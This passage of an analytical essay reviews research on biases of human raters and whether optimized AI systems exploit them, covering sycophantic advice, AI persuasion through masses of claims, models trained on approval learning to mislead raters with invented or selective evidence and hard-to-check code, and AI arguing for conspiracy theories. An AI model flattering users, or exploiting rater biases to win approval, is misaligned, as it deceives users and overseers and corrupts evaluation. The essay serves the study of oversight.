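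*The Fairest Test*, a researcher's account of experiments with arguments tailored to each participant, reports that mild counterarguments to deeply held views made people less certain, while vitriolic ones hardened their attitudes. A checker who compared polite and hostile versions of an unwelcome answer might therefore find that the rater's verdict changes with tone. But optimizing for approval is unlikely to produce the hostile version.

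### Are numerate people more biased?

The table task comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave some people data on whether a skin cream helped a rash, and gave others the same numbers as data on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns cut crime. People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream question. On the gun ban, they kept that advantage only when the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. The researchers concluded that people use their skill selectively, to defend what their side believes. If so, hiring more skilled raters might make the problem worse.

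This part of the result has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists earlier replication attempts: one success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Researchers disagreed about some of the failures. A 2017 guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, questioned whether one of the studies was a convincing replication, and two of the original researchers argued that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures.

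Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a representative panel of Americans, about twice as many as in the original study, and gave each person one of five political topics. People with better number skills were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed the political bias, while the more numerate half showed no significant bias.

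The simpler effect, that people misread data they dislike, has more support. In the same study, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues also found that ideology affected how 746 people in Western Europe read data on immigration, but they did not find more polarization among the most numerate. However, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics.

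McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, looked at the reasons people gave. Across three studies with 2,799 participants, people reached correct conclusions more often when they liked them, but they got there through convenient arguments rather than valid statistical ones. Like the rater who approves the padded answer about free buses, they were right for bad reasons. Statistical training didn't reduce the bias.

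### Wishes and prior beliefs

None of this proves that wishes are responsible. People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, and a belief can affect how someone reads evidence even if they don't want it to be true. Kunda reports that by the 1970s critics had raised this objection against all the research on motivated reasoning.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) apply a version of the objection to the two standard experiments. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a welcome or an unwelcome source, as in the research on party endorsements. Both manipulations change more than the reader's motive. For example, the reader usually also has reason to think an unwelcome conclusion is unlikely.

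A small calculation shows how this can produce the same pattern. Suppose two raters read a report that ridership rose after a city abolished fares. Neither cares what the answer is. Both assume that half of such reports are sound and always correct, while the other half are worthless and equally likely to find a rise or no rise. The first rater begins 90 percent sure that free buses raise ridership, and the second begins 10 percent sure. By Bayes' rule, the first should think the report is sound with probability

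(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64,

while for the second the figure is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

One rater finds the report fairly credible and the other dismisses it, yet both have reasoned correctly from where they started.

The table task is less open to this defense because participants only have to say what the numbers show, not whether they believe them. But people who find the arithmetic hard may still guess from their prior beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate prior belief from political preference by accounting for what participants believed beforehand. The advantage for politically welcome answers fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points, while agreement with a prior belief added about another 6 points. In a 2024 experiment that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Celniker and Ditto asked people separately what they believed about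 a policy and whether they supported it, and found that both affected people's ratings of a study's methods. Even this doesn't fully isolate the two influences, since people may believe something because they want it to be true.

An invariance check can miss either influence, because a paraphrase changes neither a rater's belief about buses nor a rater's wish. The difference between the two matters more when a developer decides what to do about a biased verdict. A rater who distrusts a report because of good earlier evidence may be judging well, and better evidence should change that rater's mind. It may be less likely to change the mind of a rater who is looking for an excuse.

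### Advice that takes the user's side

The closest available case of influence that survives a change of presentation comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models, which included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama available in 2025, did so 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

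The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from the forum. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with an AI system that took their side or opposed them. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior.

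| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got a validating reply with people who got a critical one. On the seven-point scale, the sense of being right increased by about 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 points. In the letters, 75 percent of people who read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who read validating ones.

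Participants also rated the validating replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice. Training a model on these ratings would reward it for taking the user's side, much as thumbs-up data helped make ChatGPT flatter its users in 2025.

The first two experiments included something like an invariance check. In the first, GPT-4o wrote validating replies, then rewrote them as critical ones in the same style, using arguments from Reddit users. It also produced a version of each reply with the same content but the casual, intimate tone of a close friend. The tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not significantly change the effect of validation on either judgment. In the second experiment, everyone read replies written by an AI system, but the researchers told half the participants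 that a person had written them. This label did not significantly affect either judgment.

The label did affect what people thought of the adviser. They rated the same replies 0.64 points higher in quality when they thought a person had written them, and trusted the supposed author more. Their doubts about AI did not protect them from its influence. A checker who looked only at quality ratings would have seen that the label mattered, but validating replies would still have scored higher than other replies.

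The effect may be partly because validating replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, and paraphrasing a reply doesn't restore what it left out. Kunda's illusion of objectivity may also have contributed. In the second experiment, validation had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants often called the validating systems "fair" or "honest", and according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical system.

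### How far the advice experiments go

Cheng and colleagues varied only tone and authorship. They did not reorder the replies, test several independent paraphrases, change anyone's mood or ask for a second verdict on another day. They also compared only averages across different people, and might have missed a small effect of tone.

In the preprint, tone did affect how moral the AI system seemed to people, and it changed the effect of validation on whether they would use the system again. The published version, which corrects for the number of comparisons, keeps only one of these results, that a warm tone altered the effect of validation on moral trust. An invariance check on people's opinions of the AI system might therefore have found an effect of tone that a check on their opinions of the dispute did not.

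In the first two experiments, a person counted as "wrong" if Reddit users had said so. The researchers found similar results on the forum posts when they used other baselines, such as the judgments of paid online workers, but a crowd can still misjudge a family quarrel, and norms differ between countries. The live chats had no crowd judgment. Participants discussed their own conflicts, which the researchers had chosen for their ambiguity, so some of those who became more convinced they were right may have been correct.

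The live comparison also lacked a neutral adviser. The researchers instructed one system to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 25 percent gap is therefore between people pushed in opposite directions, and the experiment can't show how much each push contributed. A neutral reply would have been hard to write, because when the researchers tried some, people often read them as approval.

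The experiments also didn't measure what participants wanted to hear. Validation had a larger effect in imagined conflicts than in people's own, where they had something at stake. That might be surprising if wishes were the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because people know more about their own conflicts and the live conversations differed in many other ways. Some participants may simply have trusted an adviser who seemed sensible. The experiments are better evidence that validation works in more than one presentation than of why it works. In the preprint, the researchers suggest that people might like validating systems less once they could see the sycophancy, which is a reason to try explaining the influence to raters.

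### Checking an AI system's answers

Raters who have no personal interest in an answer can still come to favor it once they have seen it. Recchia and colleagues studied this in 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, hired to catch an AI system's mistakes on 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They gave a second estimate after reading an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

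GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. The freelancers were right 74 percent of the time without the guidance and 73 percent with it, so hours of checking did not make them more accurate than the system. When the system was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose when they read it and again after they researched it. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

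Experts judged that only 39 percent of the system's suggestions on questions it got wrong would help a nonexpert find the right answer. The research still had some connection to merit, because people moved less toward the system's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Rising confidence in a wrong answer is not enough to prove it. Suppose a rater starts out 75 percent sure that the system is right, and 20 minutes of research would expose 30 percent of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a correct one. If the research turns up nothing, the rater should become

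0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 81 percent

sure, even if the answer happens to be one of the wrong ones. Some of the increase may therefore have been reasonable. It becomes a bias if people take a fruitless search as stronger evidence than it is, or notice the details that fit and pass over those that don't.

Two other results suggest that people often defer to a system instead of evaluating it. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. They were right 69 percent of the time, while the model alone was right 75 percent. Showing them the model's arguments for both options raised their accuracy to 73 percent, still no better than the model. The researchers also reanalyzed conversations from a 2022 study in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with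 more wrong answers. People may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest, which would raise their scores without helping them catch its mistakes.

These experiments suggest that an invariance check could mislead if the rater reads up on the subject between the first verdict and the second, though none of them included such a check. The rater may judge a wrong answer more favorably the second time. The experiments used simple procedures and mostly people without expertise in the subject, so specialists or a structured debate might produce better judgments.

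Recchia and colleagues also worry about cases where evaluators can guess the system's answer before they begin. If a company asks its staff to check whether a new model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals, the staff may expect the answer to be yes, because the model is usually right about other things and the company would like to release it.

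## Rules of thumb that most raters share

An optimizer writing for thousands of raters would gain more from a weakness that nearly all of them share than from one that only some have, such as loyalty to a particular party or a wish for a particular conclusion to be true. Heuristics are a likely source of shared weaknesses. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that people use to answer a hard question by answering an easier one instead.

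For example, someone who can't tell whether a claim is true may judge it by how easy it is to process. This is often sensible, because ease of processing and truth frequently go together in the real world. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that people therefore learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. The rule fails when something other than truth makes a claim easy to process.

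For the purposes of an invariance check, a heuristic is "deep" if most people share it, don't notice themselves using it, and often keep using it after someone has explained it to them. Unlike a wording effect, such as the appeal of "90 percent survive", it can depend on features that a faithful paraphrase has to keep, such as how many studies an answer cites or how often it makes the same point. In the simple model of a rater's score, whatever an answer gains this way is part of the constant bias b.

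### Repetition and belief

One such rule is to treat a repeated statement as more likely to be true. Psychologists call the result the illusory truth effect and have studied it for almost fifty years. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues, in which participants judged whether statements were true, including false ones such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, they judged a mix of new and repeated statements. The repeated statements seemed truer to them than the new ones, whether or not they were true.

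Knowledge does not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* reports that repetition raises belief in claims whose truth people already know as well as in unfamiliar ones. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that even people who accept climate science find climate-skeptical claims more believable after repetition. It attributes this to people being more sensitive to a feeling of ease than to its source. Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising with the number of repetitions.

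The illusory truth effect has replicated well. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found significant results in 96 percent of studies, which suggested that researchers were leaving failures unpublished, and Ye and colleagues saw signs of this too. After they corrected for it, repetition still raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60 percent of the time.

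Several of their comparisons resemble the changes in an invariance check:

| Condition | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 |
| Repeated in different words | 0.63 |
| No warning before the final ratings | 0.37 |
| Warning that some statements may be false | 0.38 |
| Final ratings later the same day | 0.33 |
| Final ratings more than a week later | 0.25 |
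| Participants judged truth at first reading | 0.10 |
| Cue at first reading that the statement was false | −0.18 |

Rewording statements did not weaken the effect of repetition on belief, although only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording and the difference between 0.36 and 0.63 was not significant. General warnings made no detectable difference, but when people received a specific cue that a statement was false, they on average believed repeated statements less than new ones.

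People who judged truth at first reading showed little or no illusory truth effect later (0.10), which is the most encouraging result for raters because they judge answers as they read them. Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to fade after about two days. *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* reports that giving people something else to do can weaken the effect, so its strength also varies with a rater's attention.

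Suppose the bus fare answer claims in its opening, middle and conclusion that free buses would pay for themselves within two years. A faithful paraphrase or a reordered version keeps all three mentions, and each mention may make the claim feel a little truer. An invariance check could add to this effect, because a rater who scores the same answer again next week has already seen its claims. The added effect would probably be small enough to be mistaken for noise. A checker can avoid it by giving each version to different raters.

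Repetition alone is unlikely to make raters accept a bad answer. Its effect is small, only 0.17 for news headlines, and did not reliably appear for extremely implausible statements. Most experiments also used short trivia statements rather than arguments. The effect appears from age 5 to age 80, but nearly all the research took place in Europe and North America, so less is known about whether raters elsewhere share it.

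### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Repetition changes raters' verdicts when it shouldn't. Scope neglect is the reverse error, in which raters fail to adjust their verdicts to the size of a benefit or harm.

The best-known example comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), which surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia about migrating waterfowl that were dying in uncovered oil ponds. The shoppers stated how much their households would pay for wire nets over the ponds to protect the birds. Each read one randomly chosen version, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

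A hundred times as many birds therefore brought in 10 percent more money. Economists measure this with the scope elasticity, which is roughly the percentage increase in willingness to pay when the quantity rises by 1 percent. Between the smallest and largest versions it was

ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) ≈ 0.02.

A value of 1 would mean that people paid in proportion to the number of birds. Daniel Kahneman's explanation is that people unconsciously swap the hard question for an easier one. They might picture a bird soaked in oil and put a price on how upsetting that picture is, which is the same however many birds there are.

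An invariance check would pass an answer that stayed at about $80 after a paraphrase, even if the answer also stayed at about $80 when the number of birds changed, as it should not. Something similar could happen with bus fares. One answer might say that free buses would get 400 people to work who can't get there now, and another might say 40,000. If both tell the story of the same night-shift nurse, raters who see only one of the answers may score them alike. An optimizer could then learn to include the nurse's story without finding a policy that helps many people.

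The bird study has more charitable readings. Someone who can spare $80 for wildlife may reasonably offer all of it to save 2,000 birds and have nothing left to add for 200,000. Each shopper also saw only one number and couldn't tell whether it was large for a bird rescue. A rater who scores a single answer has the same difficulty, while one who compares two answers can see the difference in size.

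The way the researchers screened the data does not seem to explain the result. They excluded 29 percent of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or were protesting against the question, but two other screening methods led to substantively the same conclusions.

The replication record is more mixed than for illusory truth. In 1992 Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that people would pay about as much for a narrow set of public services as for a much broader one that included it. More recently, a Swedish survey, *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY*, also failed to find that people would pay more for a larger expected health improvement, though its participants may not have understood the small probabilities involved. By contrast, *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) defends an earlier survey in which people were willing to pay significantly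 more for a larger benefit, against critics who said the increase was too small.

Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, argues that many studies with supposedly mixed results do show sensitivity to scope under some conditions. He also objects that a review by critics of these surveys left out experiments in which the same person values several quantities. The critics suggested 0.2 or 0.5 as possible minimum elasticities. Whitehead considers these thresholds arbitrary, but the elasticity in the bird study is far below both.

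Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Exxon hired the bird researchers after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected such surveys to help determine what it owed. One of the researchers has written that Exxon did not influence their choice of topics. Whitehead worked for the State of Florida on its case against BP. The fairest conclusion is that people often respond too little to scope, and how much they respond depends on the survey.

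A rater's state may also matter here. *Frozen by stress* reports that stress makes people less sensitive to scope. One experiment asked 248 people what they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. But the study measured chronic stress, which a rater would probably still have on another day.

### A mass of checkable claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can benefit from a widely shared rule of thumb. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions.

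Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, explained their view, and then chatted with a model for two to ten turns. In most conversations, the model had instructions to persuade them. They then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. These ratings are verdicts, though participants were not grading the model's work as hired raters would.

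The models used eight strategies, chosen at random, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail in the preprint of the same paper. The strategies included telling stories, drawing out the person's own views before arguing (deep canvassing), saying that other people agree, and moral reframing. One prompt told the model to present a lot of facts and evidence. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

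The information prompt worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The researchers also compared other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| A reward model choosing replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Information prompt instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 |
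| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| A reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

Moral reframing and deep canvassing are missing from the table because they did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

Using GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers, the researchers then counted the checkable claims the models had made, 466,769 in all. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more. The researchers calculated this correlation from the averages of only eight strategies. It was 0.77, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect. They estimated the slope more precisely, with each additional claim associated with 0.30 points more persuasion and an interval from 0.23 to 0.38.

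The study randomized which strategy a model used, but not how many claims it made. A model told to use facts may also write more clearly or stay closer to the subject, which could account for some of the persuasion. In later tests, the same prompt made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models much less persuasive.

The reward model's results suggest that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it at each turn to choose the reply with the highest predicted persuasion from at least 12 candidates. Among the open-source models, this selection added 2.32 points of persuasion to a baseline of 7.3, but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about a third of a point. Unless the claims in the chosen replies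 were unusually effective, something else about those replies made them more persuasive.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate by the researchers' standard. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent were accurate with the information prompt and 78 percent with other prompts. That version was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Selection by the reward model lowered the open-source models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

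False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to make things up did not significantly change its persuasiveness, but this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The false claims may simply result from a model having to produce claims quickly.

A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 percent of their original change of opinion. Most moods don't last that long. However, a rater in an invariance check would read the same argument twice, and nobody in these experiments did.

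### Longer replies and expert debaters

Later experiments varied the amount of information more directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

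The researchers then limited one group of AI conversations to the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. People also rated the limited AI system about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would be rewarding it for making more claims.

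Readers largely failed to distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. How strongly readers felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate (correlation of 0.05).

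Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data cannot separate. Each claim may persuade people a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which is the heuristic behind the answer with eighteen irrelevant studies.

Under all three explanations, rewording and reordering should preserve much of the effect, because both keep every claim. Cutting 37 claims to 12 would weaken the effect, but it would also remove some of the answer's stated support, so it would no longer be an invariance check. These are predictions, because the researchers did not paraphrase their conversations or give them to the same people again.

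### Claims compared with identity appeals

These results complicate the claim that identity appeals are the main danger. Moral reframing, which appeals to a person's values, did worse than no strategy at all, and knowing a participant's age, party and opinions added less than half a point. An answer full of plausible claims may be a stronger exploit than one that appeals to the reader's identity. It also works on a mixed pool of raters. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined.

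The comparison has gaps. Tying an argument to someone's values is different from telling them where their party stands, and in the research on party leaders, the leader's position often changed opinions more than a message full of evidence did. The experiments also tested only the personalization that models of the time could produce. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that Matz and colleagues found a clearer benefit from tailoring messages to people's psychological profiles. An optimizer can also combine approaches by putting forty claims and an endorsement in the same answer.

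### When it is reasonable to count claims

People who change their minds after reading 37 claims may be behaving sensibly. They usually can't check the claims during a conversation, and most of the claims in these experiments were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues connect their results to earlier research in which voters learned most from messages about candidates they knew little about, much as someone rationally updating on evidence would.

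Many independent claims can together be good evidence even when each one is weak. Suppose a rater thinks it equally likely that free buses would or would not raise ridership, and that each supporting claim is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if they would. Ten independent claims multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2, so the rater should become about 86 percent confident that free buses would raise ridership.

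Now suppose the author can produce ten plausible claims for either side. The rater would have seen ten claims whether or not free buses raise ridership, so the number of claims is not evidence, and the rater should stay at 50 percent unless the content of the claims gives a reason to move. If the rater still goes to 86 percent, a normally reasonable habit has enabled an exploit under the counterfactual definition.

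In these experiments, the researchers assigned each model a position to argue for, with equal numbers leaning left and right. A model that gave 25 facts for a policy could probably have found 25 against it. AI systems can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

A system can mislead readers while reporting only true facts. Suppose a hundred facts bear on whether buses should be free, half in favor and half against. If the system reports only twenty of the favorable ones, a reader who takes them for a fair sample will conclude that the evidence is almost all on one side. Fact-checking every sentence would not reveal the omission.

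People who are reasoning about the evidence should discount it when they learn that its author had to argue one side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, which had the information prompt and argued for one of 60 policies that earlier participants had found persuasive. It moved opinions by 12.6 points when people received no disclosure and by 13.1 when it was labeled as an AI system. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would take and that it should hide its aim, and their opinions moved by 6.3 points.

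People therefore used the information about the source, so their response to long lists was not purely automatic. Still, half of the effect remained after a full explanation. Some of that remainder may have been reasonable, because a one-sided advocate can still report useful facts, and the experiment did not measure how far a perfectly rational reader would have moved. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the disclosure could also lose some of its force as people get used to it, which would be a problem for raters who see the same notice above every answer they score.

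## How likely a capable optimizer is to find strong exploits

Applied to human raters, the selection argument's premises about existence, reach and score become three claims:

- Raters have stable biases that persist across wordings, orders and days.
- A search can find inputs that use those biases.
- Some of those inputs are persuasive enough to outrank honest work.

Research on party loyalty, flattering advice and repeated statements supports the first claim best. It supports the second less well because researchers designed most of the experiments by hand instead of having a program search for whatever worked. It provides little evidence on the third because few of the experiments compared a misleading answer with a good honest one. Experiments that set an optimizer against human judgment provide better evidence on the second and third claims.

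### Adversaries trained on models of people

An early demonstration used simple games instead of text. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, recorded people playing each game and trained a small neural network to predict their next move. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network toward a chosen behavior, and tested the adversary on new people. The network stood in for people during the adversary's training, as a reward model stands in for raters.

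In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices paid a reward. The adversary decided when each square would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Its goal was to make people prefer one particular square. The 157 participants chose that square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary did somewhat better against the network, which chose the square 76.4 percent of the time.

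The second game had 350 rounds, in which people had to press a key for a common symbol and do nothing for a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This adversary received no information about the person playing, so its sequence of symbols was closer to a text written for many raters than to a conversation.

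In the third game, people could entrust money to the adversary, which received triple the amount and chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its earnings made significantly more than one that returned random amounts. It returned generous amounts in the early rounds, then kept more once people trusted it.

These results support the second claim, since each adversary influenced people it had never practiced on. They also show that an adversary's success depends heavily on its model of the target. The adversary trained to steer people in the first game was much less effective against a standard learning algorithm, which chose the intended square only 55.2 percent of the time. But nobody in these games had to judge an argument, and continuing to choose a square that has been giving rewards is not obviously a mistake.

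Google DeepMind (2024) described a similar effect with pictures. Researchers altered a photograph of a vase in two ways, so that a computer vision model labeled one version a cat and the other a truck. When asked which version looked more like a cat, people typically felt that their choice was arbitrary, but they chose the "cat" version more often than chance. The effect was slight, and it appeared because people had to pick one of two options, as raters do when they compare responses.

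### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to ordinary AI development, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on signals that imitated human approval, without instructing them to deceive anyone, and then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions, never saw the same question twice, and did not know which model had produced an answer.

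Training made raters approve more answers, although the answers were barely more accurate. The last two columns show how often raters accepted wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
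| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model's output, so a few gullible people did not account for the result.

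In the reading task, the trained models contradicted themselves less and offered more convincing evidence, some of it invented or quoted selectively. In the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the raters thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the approval signal rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

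This is good evidence that a search can find inputs that exploit raters' weaknesses, but weaker evidence that those inputs outrank honest work. Raters judged one answer at a time, so the experiment did not measure how often a misleading answer would beat a correct one in a direct comparison. Raters also had only three minutes, too little time to properly read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). With an hour, they might have caught many of the mistakes. If so, an invariance check that varied time pressure could have exposed the mistakes, though one that paraphrased the answers and kept the selective quotations probably would not have.

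### Results from 2025 and 2026

Meta has since tested an optimizer on a much larger public. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on how often people clicked earlier advertisements, then trained a language model to write advertising text that scored well. For ten weeks, 34,849 advertisers received suggestions from either this model or one that had only imitated good advertisements. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval for the increase of about 0.7 to 13 percent. Clicks do not measure merit, and a clearer description of a good product would also attract them. The experiment shows that one round of training on people's reactions can produce text that new people click slightly more often in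 ordinary life.

Optimization does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03, which was not significant. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain from training a model to imitate successful conversations, but a clear gain from using a reward model to choose replies. Nobody can yet predict from the training method alone how much more persuasive a model will become.

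Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training in their data. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9.4 for the average system they tested. That is a substantial gain, but it is far from being able to convince anyone of anything. About 30 percent of the combined system's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average system.

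*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a bad case can compete with a good one. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI system instructed to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking in the first three experiments rated 91 percent of the theories false.

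In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the system argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size was not significant. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a case for a theory would beat one of a case against it about 59 percent of the time. A developer who trained on those ratings would be favoring the mostly false side. (The paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments gives the higher ratings to the arguments against, which contradicts its own discussion and may be a misprint.)

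Part of this advantage may exist because people had picked theories they half believed, so a system arguing against one was contradicting them. The systems were also only following instructions, and no one searched for the most persuasive text. Still, the experiment suggests that truth alone gives an argument little advantage with readers who cannot check it.

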